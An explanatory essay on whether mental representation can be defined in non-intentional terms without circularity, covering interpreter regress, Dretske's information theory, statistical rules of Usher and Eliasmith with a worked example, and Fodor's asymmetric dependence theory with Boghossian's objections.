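# Can Mental Representation Be Defined Without Circularity?

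## How a definition of representation can become circular

A mental representation is an internal state that is about something and can be wrong about it. The belief that it will rain tomorrow is about tomorrow's weather, and it is false if tomorrow is dry. Cognitive scientists explain seeing, remembering and planning by supposing that brains form, store and transform such states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* traces the idea back at least to Aristotle and counts percepts and images as representations, along with beliefs. Its examples include an accurate visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red and an inaccurate mental image of George Washington with dreadlocks.

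What makes a state a representation is much less settled. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", a technical word with no special link to intending. Many of them want to explain this property in non-intentional terms, which can be applied without saying what anything means, refers to or is about. These include "cause", "weight" and "offspring", but not "believes", "signifies" or "map of". The philosopher Jerry Fodor expressed the conviction behind this aim in 1987, when he wrote that if states really are about things, this must be because of properties that are not themselves cases of aboutness. A definition that relies on aboutness anywhere in its wording does not identify those properties and is therefore circular, though the circularity can be hard to see.

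### Vehicle and content

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing. The content is what that state represents, or how it represents things as being. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine together cause a third. One mapping links these states to numerals, and another links the numerals to numbers, say 2, 3 and 5. The machine adds if, for other numbers too, the states mapped to two numbers cause the state mapped to their sum. Only the vehicles do any causing in the machine, not the numbers they represent.

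A representation's content sets the condition under which it is accurate. When that condition isn't met, the state misrepresents. Someone who mistakes a cow in the fog for a horse is in a state with the content "horse", though no horse is there. Any definition of representation has to allow for such errors, and this is one of the hardest things to do without circularity.

### The map and its reader

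On a map of London, a blue band stands for the Thames. The band has the same shape as the river, but matching shape does not seem to be enough for representation. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) describes a slab whose markings happen to match the layout of a town, Twin Peaks. Since the match is a coincidence, it would be odd to call the slab a map. If someone then makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who plans to visit the town, the pattern does seem to represent the town. The pattern is the same as before, but a person now intends it as a map.

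A map of London seems to represent London because people read it that way. But to read it, a person must have beliefs about the map and the city, such as the belief that a blue band stands for a river. Those beliefs are also representations. If they too represent only because someone reads them, there must be a further reader, either inside the first or separate from her, with further beliefs. Otherwise, the beliefs get their content without a reader, and the map example doesn't explain how.

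Philosophers distinguish derived from original content. Derived content, like that of maps and road signs, depends on someone's interpretation. Original content does not; Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, defines it as the sort that other intentional phenomena do not explain. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate derived content with an American vending machine that enters a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug also puts it into that state, and its owners call this a mistake. If the machine were moved to Panama, it would also accept the quarter-balboa, which for years had the same weight, thickness and metal as the quarter. There an American quarter would count as the slug. The mechanism is the same in both countries, so the standard of error, like the content, must be derived from what the owners want the machine to do.

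Whether anything has original content is in dispute. Dennett and Haugeland recommend treating mental states as representations while denying the common intuition that their content is intrinsic. Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) that Dennett's arguments do not show that thoughts lack intrinsic content. The dispute is less sharp if "original" means only "not dependent on another's interpretation". Original content in that sense need not be intrinsic or mysterious, since it could depend on causes, on evolutionary history or on how a state fits into a larger system.

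### Four faults

A definition of representation can go in a circle in several ways, and curing one of them may leave the others untouched.

A definition is most plainly circular when it repeats the word it defines, as in "A state represents a horse if it serves as a representation of a horse." Replacing the repeated word with a synonym hides the problem without removing it. An entry on intentionality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to say mental states have intentionality is to say that they are mental representations or that they have contents. This is a good introductory gloss, and the entry does not offer it as a reduction. A reduction along these lines would explain intentionality by content, content by representation, and representation by intentionality again. Logicians guard against circularity by barring the defined term from the defining clause in what the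 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes as the normal form of a definition.

The fault in the map example is the interpreter regress, which has a well-known counterpart in the theory of vision. Light forms an image on the retina. It is circular to explain seeing by supposing that something in the brain looks at this image, because looking is itself a kind of seeing. The inner viewer, called the homunculus or "little man", would have to see the image, and so would need a viewer of its own.

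The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce included an interpreter in his definition of a sign. In a formula that *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes, a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity", and creates in that person's mind an equivalent or more developed sign, which Peirce called its interpretant. When smoke is a sign of fire, for example, the interpretant is the understanding of smoke as a sign of fire. In his early account, of 1867–8, every sign must have an interpretant and every interpretant is itself a sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains that the series of signs therefore cannot end. A last sign would have no interpretant, so it would not be a sign. It then could not be the interpretant of the sign before it, so that one would not be a sign either, and so on back through the series. The series also cannot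 have a beginning, because Peirce took every sign to be the interpretant of an earlier one.

Peirce saw this and did not mind. He was arguing against the followers of Descartes, who believed that some cognitions are not determined by any earlier cognition of the same object, and an endless series of thoughts suited his case. By 1903 he had dropped the claim that an infinite chain precedes every sign; scholars disagree about how much of the rest he kept. Given his aim, it was reasonable for him to accept the series. An endless series need not involve any contradiction, and someone who asks why this puff of smoke means fire may learn something from hearing about the next thought in line. But the series does not explain why anything means anything, just as tracing a borrowed book back through its previous borrowers does not explain why the book exists.

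A third fault, which is harder to spot, is to include a condition that presupposes content. Speaks lists a candidate definition from Robert Stalnaker, on which a state has the content that something is so if its being so would cause the state "under epistemically ideal conditions", roughly, conditions ideal for finding things out. If the state is meant to be about horses, ideal conditions include good light, short range and no fog. But good light makes a faint star impossible to see, and short range is no use for seeing bacteria without a microscope. Whoever lists the conditions therefore seems to need to know beforehand what the state is about. A general formula such as "conditions in which the thinker makes no mistake" is no better, since a mistake is a state whose content does not fit the facts.

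A defender could try to specify the conditions for each state by distance, brightness and the like. That would answer the complaint only if the reason for choosing one list of conditions over another did not depend on the state's content. Egan makes a similar point about theories that ground a state's content in its causes. She thinks the remaining problem is to determine which content a state has without illicitly appealing to intentional or semantic notions.

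The last fault is in the explanation that a definition supports. Checking the definition's vocabulary will not reveal it, because every term can be non-intentional. Suppose a theorist holds that a rat's inner state means "food on the left" because turning left in that state gets the rat fed. If someone asks why the rat found the food, the theorist answers that its state correctly represented food on the left. Replacing "represented" with its definition turns this answer into "turning left got the rat fed because turning left gets it fed", so the state's content does not explain the rat's success.

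This matters because we posit representations largely to explain behaviour. In *Minds, Materialism and Mental Representation*, a student thesis on whether accounts of this kind can escape circularity, Hegarty uses the stock example of a belief that there is beer in the fridge. Together with a desire for beer, the belief explains a walk to the fridge, and it does so because of what it is about. If the belief got its content from the walk's success, the explanation would be circular. Critics make a related objection to accounts on which a state's biological function fixes its content, but the circularity is harder to show there because those accounts use past successes to explain present ones.

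### Dependence that does no harm

It would be a mistake to conclude that no representation may figure in the explanation of another. Mathematicians define terms by way of themselves all the time. The rule for raising a number to a power has two clauses:

$$m^{0} = 1, \qquad m^{n+1} = m^{n} \cdot m$$

The right-hand clause defines a power in terms of another power. This is harmless because each step uses a smaller exponent, until the exponent reaches 0. Finding 2³ requires 2², which requires 2¹, which requires 2⁰. The left-hand clause, called the base clause, gives 2⁰ as 1 without referring to another power. Doubling 1 three times then gives 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions describes the circularity of such a definition as "entirely on the surface", because an equivalent definition exists in which the defined term does not appear on both sides.

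Derived content can work in the same way. A base clause would state, in non-intentional terms, when an internal state represents something. A further clause would say that a map, word or gauge represents whatever people use it to stand for, and that using it this way consists in having internal states the base clause already covers. What a map of London represents would then depend on its readers' beliefs and intentions, whose own content the base clause explains. Part of this programme is well under way. Speaks describes a theory, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, that explains an expression's meaning by what speakers mean when they use it, and explains what speakers mean by the beliefs they intend to produce in their hearers. Critics point out that people also use language in solitary thought, and that they sometimes communicate without the elaborate intentions the theory requires.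 But its reliance on intentions is not a flaw, because it aims to explain only derived content and leaves original content to another theory.

Everything then depends on the base clause. The entry on definitions again provides an example, this time of a definition that lacks one and is entirely circular. Let a thing be G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Socrates is G, and people other than these three are not. Whether Plato is G remains open, because the definition is consistent with either answer. Aristotle's case is contradictory, since supposing that he is G implies that he is not, and supposing that he is not implies that he is. Some logicians accept definitions like this one because they settle a range of cases and so give real guidance.

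Suppose a thing is a representation if, and only if, some representation interprets it, and grant that "interprets" is already clear. This definition excludes anything that nothing interprets, but it never establishes that anything is a representation, because it has no starting case like Socrates. Two states that interpret each other are in Plato's position, since the definition is satisfied whether we call both of them representations or neither. The same is true of an endless chain of interpreters. More exactly, then, the problem with the map-reader as a complete account is that it is consistent with both a world full of representations and a world that has none.

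### Defining a thing and describing it

A theorist has to use representations to state a theory of representation, but this does not make the theory circular. Her words, diagrams and equations all represent, as do her beliefs about the subject. In using them, she assumes only that she can represent, not what she set out to explain. The terms used to describe a thing need not be among the conditions that make it what it is. A geologist uses sentences to describe granite, for example, but sentences are not part of what makes a rock granite.

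The entry on definitions describes an old distinction between nominal and real definitions. One finds a term's nominal definition by studying the word's meaning and use, and its real definition by studying the things to which the word applies. Chemists did the latter when they identified water with H₂O. On the usual view, that identity holds in every possible case, yet nobody could have derived it from the ordinary sense of "water". Those who want to define representation in non-intentional terms are mostly after something similar, so it is no objection to them that "cause" or "natural selection" is not part of what people mean by "about".

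Egan's example of an adding machine shows when description becomes definition. Suppose the machine's states stand for numbers only because an engineer chose to interpret them that way. Their content then depends partly on her interpretation, so a definition of that content must also explain her interpretation. A rough test is whether the content would remain without the theorist. A river would flow at the same rate if no hydrologist had measured it, whereas a label that exists only in a laboratory notebook would be lost with the notebook. Some philosophers conclude that content does depend partly on the interests of those who ascribe it, and they reject the demand for a full reduction.

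### Three questions and a test

Much confusion comes from conflating three questions that need separate answers. The first is what makes a state a representation at all. The second is what determines its content, so that it means "horse" and not "cow". The third is how the first representation arose, when there were no earlier ones to give it content.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, separates the first two by giving each its own clause. On his account, a state is a representation if it passes between a sender and a receiver that both have suitable biological functions. Its content is the condition in the world that explains why the receiver's responses succeeded in the past. William Ramsey, whose argument Hegarty reports, thinks that other philosophers have worked too much on content and too little on what makes a state function as a representation. Hegarty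 follows him in using John Searle's Chinese room to show the difference between having content and functioning as a representation. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rule book and passes out the symbols it pairs with them, so he seems fluent to the people outside. The symbols have meanings and his answers are right, but the meanings play no part in how he uses the symbols. Ramsey therefore requires that a state have content and that the system use the state because of that content. Many states that neuroscientists call representations might not meet this strict requirement.

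The question of how representation originated is partly independent of the others, just as a biologist can say what a living cell is without knowing how the first one formed. But if a definition requires every representation to depend on an earlier one, there could never have been a first, so considering origins can at least reveal a regress.

The first step in testing a proposed definition is to list its terms, including those in its background conditions, and check whether each can be specified in non-intentional terms. "Normal", "ideal", "use", "signal" and "information" need particular scrutiny, because each has an everyday sense that involves meaning or purpose and a technical sense that may not. The second step is to check whether the definition allows error, gives states determinate contents, and excludes most physical states. Egan sets out these requirements, some as widely accepted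 constraints and some from a list of Ramsey's, and she points out that error and determinacy are linked. Suppose that cats usually cause a certain state, but a large rat on a dark night causes it too. If nothing settles whether the state means "cat" or "cat or large rat", nothing settles whether the state is mistaken when the rat causes it.

The two steps are independent, as two crude definitions show. The first says that a thing represents whatever its reader takes it to stand for. This does well on the later requirements: a map can put the Thames in the wrong place, its reader's beliefs determine which river it is a map of, and pebbles that nobody reads represent nothing. But it fails the vocabulary check, because "takes it to stand for" already assumes representation. The second definition says that a state represents whatever causes it. This passes the vocabulary check but fails nearly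 all the later requirements. If a cow causes the "horse" state, the cow becomes part of what that state represents, so there is no error. The cow, the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina are all causes, so there is no single content. The definition also implies that a sunburn represents the sun. Causal theories of content start with this second definition and add conditions to it, each of which must also pass the vocabulary check.

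## Causes and correlations

Causal and informational theories try to define the content of a mental state by its links to the world, such as causation and correlation. These links need no interpreter. A fuel gauge moves with the petrol in the tank whether or not anyone looks at it. Similarly, horses regularly cause certain inner states in people who see them, through light reaching the eye. It is difficult to specify, without relying on content, which of a state's many causes determines what it means.

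### Information as certainty

The American philosopher Fred Dretske made an early systematic attempt in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal R carries the information that F if R makes F certain given some background k, while k alone does not:

$$P(F \mid R, k) = 1, \qquad P(F \mid k) < 1$$

Dretske let k stand for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Suppose a key lies in one of three boxes. Anna has found the first box empty, and Ben has not looked in it. Both now see that the second box is empty. Given what Anna knows, the key must be in the third box, but Ben is left with two possibilities. The same sight carries information to Anna that it does not carry to Ben, because she already knew the first box was empty. Since knowing is itself a state with content, a definition of content that rests on this notion of information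 seems to assume what it is meant to explain.

One way to avoid this circularity is to treat the definition like the rule for powers, where each step uses a smaller exponent. Anna's knowledge of the first box came from an earlier signal, whose information depended on less background knowledge, and so on back to signals that inform a receiver who knows nothing. The definition then needs a base clause for those first signals, which must produce certainty without relying on prior knowledge.

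The other way is to replace knowledge with physical conditions, as Artiga and Sebastián do when they state the definition in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. For a fuel gauge, these would be a charged battery and an intact wire, neither of which has content. But choosing the conditions because the needle follows the fuel under them would rely on the gauge's content, which is the same problem that "ideal conditions" has. Similarly, the probabilities cannot be anyone's degrees of belief, because degrees of belief have contents, as Roche and Sober point out in *Disjunction and Distality*.

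Even with a clean background, Dretske's condition is too strict to define representation on its own. Artiga and Sebastián give two reasons. First, in nature, one state hardly ever makes another certain. Second, if a state represents a horse only when it makes the presence of a horse certain, it can never represent a horse that isn't there, so it can never be wrong.

### The disjunction problem

A simpler rule is that a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur. Boghossian states this rule in *Naturalizing Content* for symbols in a "language of thought", the inner words that, on some theories, make up our thoughts. It is the crude rule that a state represents whatever causes it, limited to causes that operate by law.

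Limiting the causes in this way does not make room for error. Suppose that a state S means "horse", but that cows seen at dusk also regularly cause it in the same person. The rule then implies that S means "horse or cow at dusk". A cow at dusk fits that description, so the apparent mistake counts as a correct use of S. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted meaning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that it also affects claims about machine-learning models, whose internal states correlate with many things at once.

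Excluding mistakes would not solve the problem, because one thought can cause another without any error. When a thought about platypuses leads to a thought about cows, no one has mistaken a platypus for a cow, yet by the rule the "cow" symbol would mean "cow or thought about platypuses". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* have a similar case, in which someone asks what kind of animal is named Fido and the hearer thinks of dogs. The hearer believes nothing false, but a causal theory still has to explain why the question is not part of what the hearer's thought means.

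A second problem concerns distance. The retinal pattern that a horse produces is also a lawful cause of the state, and it involves no error. Choosing the horse over the retinal pattern, and over still earlier causes, is what Roche and Sober call the distality problem. They allow that some beliefs are about retinas, but a theory on which no belief is about anything farther away must be wrong.

### Rules of strongest dependence

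More recent informational theories give up certainty and compare probabilities. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not include the object that did cause it this time. In the form that Artiga and Sebastián give, a state $R_i$ represents $S_i$ if two inequalities hold:

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad \text{for every other candidate } S_j$$

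$$P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j) \quad \text{for every other state } R_j$$

The first condition requires $S_i$ to be better at setting off this state than any other candidate in the world. The second requires $S_i$ to be more probable when this state occurs than when any other state does. A dog detector and a general mammal detector may both respond to dogs, but a dog is more probable when the dog detector responds, so only the dog detector represents dogs.

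In *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005), the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith proposes a related rule. A vehicle's referent is the set of causes that has "the highest statistical dependence with the neural responses ...", provided these causes do not fall under the computational description of the nervous system. This condition keeps neurons from merely representing the neurons that feed into them. He defines a cause as something that transfers energy to the vehicle, which excludes accidental correlations such as that between a clock striking twelve in one city and Eliasmith going to lunch in another. He measures statistical dependence by mutual information.

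That term covers two quantities that can disagree. Usher's first inequality goes with pointwise information, which scores a single kind of event, namely the state's firing when the thing is present:

$$i(R;S) = \log_2 \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R)}$$

Average mutual information takes in all four combinations of firing or silence with presence or absence, and weights each by how often it occurs:

$$I(R;S) = \sum_{r,s} P(r,s)\, \log_2 \frac{P(r,s)}{P(r)\,P(s)}$$

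Suppose an animal meets a horse in 45 per cent of its encounters, a cow by day in another 45 per cent, and a cow at dusk in the remaining 10 per cent. One of its internal states fires with probability 0.9 when it meets a horse, 0.02 when it meets a cow by day, and 0.6 when it meets a cow at dusk, so the state fires in 47.4 per cent of encounters overall. The scores, in bits, are as follows.

| Candidate | Share of encounters | Probability of firing | Pointwise information | Average mutual information |
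|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Horse or cow at dusk | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Cow at dusk | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Cow by day | 0.45 | 0.02 | −4.57 | 0.59 |

Pointwise information is highest for "horse". The probability of firing for a combined category is a weighted average of the probabilities for its parts, so adding a weaker trigger to a stronger one always lowers the score. Usher's first inequality therefore selects "horse" and counts a firing at a cow at dusk as an error. His second inequality does not help to choose between "horse" and "horse or cow at dusk", because both are much more probable given that this state has fired (0.85 and 0.98) than given a state that responds mainly to cows.

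Average mutual information gives the opposite result. Every firing at a cow at dusk counts as noise if the category is "horse", but most of that noise disappears if the category is "horse or cow at dusk", and the score rises from 0.49 to 0.59. "Cow by day" scores as high as the disjunction in the table, because the average treats a category and its complement alike. A rule based on average mutual information must therefore also require that the category make firing more likely.

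Eliasmith replies to the main difficulty with the case of a "dog" vehicle that a cat sometimes sets off. He argues that the vehicle does not represent "dogs or this cat" because, under all stimulus conditions taken together, this cat depends more strongly on the vehicle for cats. It goes with the "dog" vehicle only under the present conditions. He also rejects "dogs or this cat under these conditions" because it mentions a stimulus condition, and it makes no sense to measure dependence on such a thing under all stimulus conditions. The same reasoning rules out "cow at dusk." "Horse" then has the highest score of the remaining candidates, since cows make firing less likely.

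### Who chooses the candidates?

Eliasmith's result now depends on counting dusk as a stimulus condition. He leaves it to the other sciences to determine what the conditions are, but he defines a change in conditions as a change in a physical variable relating the referent to the representation, such as distance, illumination or relative velocity. He admits that it can be hard to separate such changes from changes in the referent. The definition also mentions the referent, which is what the rule is supposed to find. One could test each candidate referent in turn, counting as conditions the variables that relate it to the state. But some states seem to be about just these variables. Eliasmith's example of a neural representation is a population of cells in the parietal cortex that encodes an object's horizontal position, in degrees from the midline. That position is a relation between the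 object and the animal, as distance is. So no single list of conditions will work for every state, and it is not obvious how to choose the list for a given state without some idea of what the state represents.

Usher's rule also needs a list of candidate contents. Suppose we divide the horses into two equal groups, those in full view and those half hidden, and the state fires with probability 0.98 for the first and 0.82 for the second. The overall figure for horses is still 0.9, but "horse in full view" now has a pointwise score of 1.05 bits, which is higher than the score for "horse". Finer divisions could raise the score again, until the state represents only horses in an ideal pose and light. Average information does not have quite this problem, but it tends to favor disjunctions, as the table shows. Roche and Sober make the dependence on a list explicit by describing a purely probabilistic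 theory as one that takes a set of candidate propositions as input, along with the probabilities.

In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) applies his approach to a model of how cortical cells learn to respond to correlated properties. He writes that when such a cell fires, one can infer that its kind is more likely to be present than "any other kind known by the network". This is circular if "known" means "represented". "Known" could instead mean only that the network has a state that responds to the kind, but that condition excludes very little, since the network already has a state that responds to cows at dusk.

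The philosopher Robert Rupert has a better answer. According to Artiga and Sebastián, he restricts his theory to natural kinds, understood liberally as the kinds that successful non-intentional science finds useful. Horses qualify, and "horse or cow at dusk" presumably does not. The restriction does not mention content, and it does not depend on the theorist's interests if the kinds exist whether or not anyone studies them. But it makes the theory narrower, because people also think about things that are not natural kinds, such as weekends and furniture. It also does not settle which cause in the chain a representation is about, since photons and types of neural state are also kinds that science finds useful.

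Rules like Usher's generally have trouble favouring a distant cause over a nearer one. Suppose horses affect the state only by way of a certain retinal pattern. Then the probability of the state given a horse is a weighted average of its probability given the pattern and its lower probability without the pattern, so it cannot exceed the probability given the pattern. If the pattern is a candidate, it therefore always does at least as well as the horse. A rule that instead chooses whatever is most probable given the state can favour the horse over the pattern if horses are common enough. But it never favours "horse" over "horse or cow at dusk", because a disjunction is never less probable than its parts. Roche and Sober examined eight probabilistic rules and 240 hybrids of them, and found that some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

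Eliasmith's proviso is meant to help with the problem of distance by excluding causes that fall under the computational description. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations as operations on representations, in which case the description already assumes which states are representations. Eliasmith could confine the description to the physical behaviour of neurons. But the proviso would still fail to exclude photons, and it would rule out representations of other states of the brain or body, which seem to exist.

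Artiga and Sebastián also think that strongest dependence mishandles some cases of misrepresentation. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. If a predator has a state that makes it leave bees alone, droneflies may set off this state at least as reliably as bees do. The state then does not represent bees, according to Usher's first inequality. But it is hard to explain why the predator leaves edible droneflies uneaten unless the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous". Rupert seems willing to accept a similarly unwelcome result for females of one species that respond more strongly to males of another. An alternative is to appeal to the state's function, which goes beyond statistics.

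They add that content should not depend on how common things are, so killing some bees should not change what a frog represents. This objection is fair to average mutual information but not to Usher's first inequality, which does not include the frequencies of the things themselves. In the example of the horses and cows, if every probability of firing stays the same but cows at dusk now make up 53 per cent of encounters and cows by day only 2 per cent, the average for "horse" becomes 0.10 bits and that for the disjunction 0.03, so "horse" now has the higher average. On this measure, a farmer could change what the animal's state means by letting the cows out only in the evening. Usher has a good reason to condition on the object instead. A vulnerable animal may raise many false alarms, so that danger is rare even when its "danger" state is active, but danger is still what sets off the state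 most reliably.

A separate problem with his second inequality is that it prevents two states from representing the same thing. If networks in the visual and auditory cortex both track a moving object, the one that makes the object's path even slightly less probable does not represent the path at all. Rupert suggests accepting near ties, but then a state with a near tie between bees and droneflies would look the same as one that really has two meanings.

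### Dretske's learning period

Dretske knew that his condition made error impossible, so he tried to allow for error by separating the period when a state acquires its content from the period afterward. During training, a learner meets horses and other animals, and someone corrects her responses until the state occurs only when a horse is there. The state then meets the strict condition and carries the information that a horse is present. It keeps this content after training ends. If a cow at dusk triggers the state a year later, it no longer carries that information but still means "horse", so it is mistaken.

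The proposal is attractive because it allows error without weakening the notion of information, and because many of our concepts do seem to come from a period of correction. But it is unclear how the training singles out "horse". Suppose the training takes place only by day and goes so well that only horses set off the state. Then the probability of a horse, given the state, is 1. The probability of either a horse or a cow at dusk is also 1, because a disjunction is certain whenever one of its alternatives is. Choosing the most specific of the certain facts would give "horse by day" rather than "horse", because daylight was certain too.

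The problem remains even if the learner never met a cow at dusk during training, because such a cow would have set off the state. If content depends on what would have happened, the state was always a detector of horses and of cows at dusk, and training just never revealed it. If content depends only on what did happen, "horse or cow at dusk" and "horse by day" fit the record as well as "horse" does. This is why Artiga and Sebastián write that the old difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise concludes that learning does not establish the possibility of misrepresentation that Dretske needed.

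If a teacher's intention to teach "horse" settles what the learner's state represents, the theory has explained one person's content by another's. The end of training raises a similar worry. If training ends when the learner has grasped the concept, the definition is circular. If it ends at some physical event, such as the last correction, it is unclear why content should be fixed from then on. Usher describes monkeys that had learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs. When their task changed, some prefrontal neurons that had responded to cats began responding to animals with long legs. He thinks those neurons now represent long-legged animals, because that is what their activity now correlates with. Dretske could allow a second learning period, but he would need to say what starts it.

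### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor tried to distinguish right from wrong causes by how the causal links depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* places his first version in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and the refined one in *A Theory of Content* (1990). Suppose both horses and cows at dusk cause a mental symbol, S. Cows at dusk cause S only because they look like horses, so if horses stopped causing S, the cows would too. But if cows at dusk stopped causing S, perhaps because the person's eyesight improved, horses would still cause it. Because the cow link depends on the horse link and not the other way round, S means "horse" on this account.

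This theory improves on the statistical rules because it does not depend on how often horses appear or how reliably they set off the state. It also covers thoughts that cause other thoughts. A saddle can make someone think of horses, but presumably only because the state is tied to horses. Fodor observed that tokens of "cow" have all sorts of causes but all mean cow, a feature of meaning he called "robustness". For the same reason, he rejected theories that look for a special situation in which only cows cause "cow".

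Fodor preferred to leave the dependence between laws as a basic notion. When pressed, he explained it in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been, and which are nearer to ours the more they resemble it. S means "horse" if some world where only horses cause S is nearer to ours than any world where something else causes S and horses do not. He needed to compare nearness because the same symbol surely means "cow" in some worlds.

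Retinal patterns also pose a problem for this theory. Horses cause S only by causing such patterns, which might also cause S without horses. So the link between horses and S appears to depend on the link between the patterns and S. Fodor replied that there is no definite set of patterns for it to depend on. Given the right background theory, almost any glimpse, whiff or sound can lead someone to conclude that a horse is near. The list of patterns is therefore open-ended, and he held that a simple symbol cannot mean an open-ended list. Boghossian has doubts about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument.

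Slater finds a different weakness, in Fodor's description of a mistake as misapplying a symbol in a "labelling" context, where the thinker is classifying something in front of her. Slater argues that Fodor leaves labelling unclear, and that the notion of applying a symbol depends on concepts it is supposed to explain. To label a thing a horse is to represent it as one. Fodor can state the dependence itself without the word "labelling", but he cannot so easily avoid it when he separates the error about the cow from the innocent thought about the saddle.

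### The beliefs in between

Boghossian argues that Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, like the theories Fodor rejected, requires a "type 1" situation, one in which only a symbol's referent can cause the symbol. Without a nearby world in which only horses cause the symbol S, nothing shows that the other links depend on the horse link in particular, rather than on some compound property that includes being a horse. Fodor accepted that his theory involves such worlds, but added that they are contrary to the laws of nature, whereas older theories took type 1 situations to be naturally possible. Boghossian grants this difference but says that his objections do not depend on it.

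Boghossian's main objection starts from the way people form beliefs. Suppose someone in Australia thinks, "There's a magpie". She may have seen a currawong, another black and white bird, but believe that there are no currawongs in Australia. Or she may have heard a currawong and believe that magpies sound like that. Or the Pope may have told her that the bird is a magpie, and she believes whatever he says. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any belief. He calls this the holism of belief fixation. It is a claim about psychology, and one can accept it without thinking that a belief's content depends on all the thinker's other beliefs.

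A type 1 situation for "magpie" must therefore exclude every set of beliefs that could lead a thinker from something else to the thought of a magpie, and there seems to be no end to these sets. Describing them as the beliefs that would mislead the thinker about magpies uses content twice, once for the beliefs and once for what they mislead her about. A non-intentional description would have to rule out all of them without mentioning what any of them is about. Boghossian finds it incredible that such a description exists.

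He then argues that even if we found such a description, we could never know that we had. To check that a physically described situation contains none of the misleading beliefs, we would need to know, in non-intentional terms, what it takes to have each of them. Theories of this kind usually offer only sufficient conditions for meaning, and we cannot use a sufficient condition to show that a belief is absent. Even if the theory did provide necessary conditions, we could not finish the check, because the list of beliefs cannot be completed.

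This second argument seems weaker. A definition can be true even if nobody can prove it, and one general fact can exclude infinitely many things at once. We can tell that a stone has none of the beliefs on the list without checking each one. But the stone also shows why the first argument is hard to answer, because the easy ways of removing the misleading beliefs also remove the thinker's ability to think about magpies. A causal theory needs a mind that still has the concept and enough beliefs to use it, but none of the beliefs that could mislead it.

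Others had come close to this argument. Barry Loewer objected in the 1980s that informational theories need to specify the circumstances in which a belief reliably carries information, and that these circumstances include the thinker's other beliefs. Brian Loar charged Fodor's theory with circularity. One way to support that charge is to ask why the cow link should depend on the horse link. The natural answer is that the person applies the symbol to cows because she takes them for horses and uses the symbol for horses. The dependence would then result from the symbol's meaning, so it could not also give the symbol its meaning. *Naturalism and Intentionality* (1994), a Berkeley dissertation, similarly concludes that Fodor's and Dretske's conditions seem to explain content only if we tacitly read them in semantic terms.

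Fodor's general reply was that his condition concerns only the causal links and how they depend on each other. Theories, instruments and experts may all help to connect horses with "horse", but the definition does not mention them, so it does not refer to the contents of anyone's beliefs. This is a fair answer to the objection that the definition uses semantic terms. Whether the condition explains anything depends on whether a purely physical description can establish the dependence, which Boghossian tested with an example.

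Fodor used the philosophers' imaginary substance XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. Most philosophers agree that our word "water" refers only to H₂O, although XYZ would also cause us to use it. On Fodor's theory, this requires that a world where only H₂O causes "water" be nearer than one where only XYZ does. He argued that the H₂O world is nearer because reaching it takes one less change. We would have to become able to tell the substances apart to reach either world, but to reach the XYZ world we would also have to lose our intention to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as our local samples. He said this argument is not circular, because we can count the extra change without mentioning that it is a change of intention.

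Boghossian replied that the physical changes need not be equal. Suppose a tiny change in our nostrils would make XYZ smell foul, but only a drastic change would make H₂O unmistakable. Then the XYZ world requires a small physical change and a change of intention, while the H₂O world requires a large physical change. By a purely physical measure, the XYZ world may well be nearer, and "water" would mean XYZ. We could avoid this by giving changes of intention a special weight, but then the measure of nearness uses content. Fodor claimed to have a sufficient condition for meaning, so a single case of this kind is enough to refute it, if the case is possible. He could insist that the dependence between laws is basic and that measures of nearness only illustrate it imperfectly, but then it is hard to see how anyone could find out which law depends on which without first knowing what the word means.

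### States that no belief mediates

Boghossian's argument from holism concerns states that other beliefs can produce, but beliefs cannot produce many other states. Eliasmith, for example, treats the firing of a single retinal cell as a representation of the brightness at one point. Beliefs do not mediate between the light and the cell, so an experimenter can describe the situation completely in terms of wavelengths, intensities and the cell's chemistry, without having to exclude an open-ended list of beliefs.

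Dretske's strict condition still fails here, because cells are noisy and sometimes fire without the stimulus. The statistical rules do better, because an experimenter can take a list of brightness levels, measure how often the cell responds to each, and find the one with the strongest statistical link to its firing. A firing in the dark then counts as an error. Usher regards misrepresentation in general as an ordinary result of noisy processing rather than a malfunction, which suits such cells.

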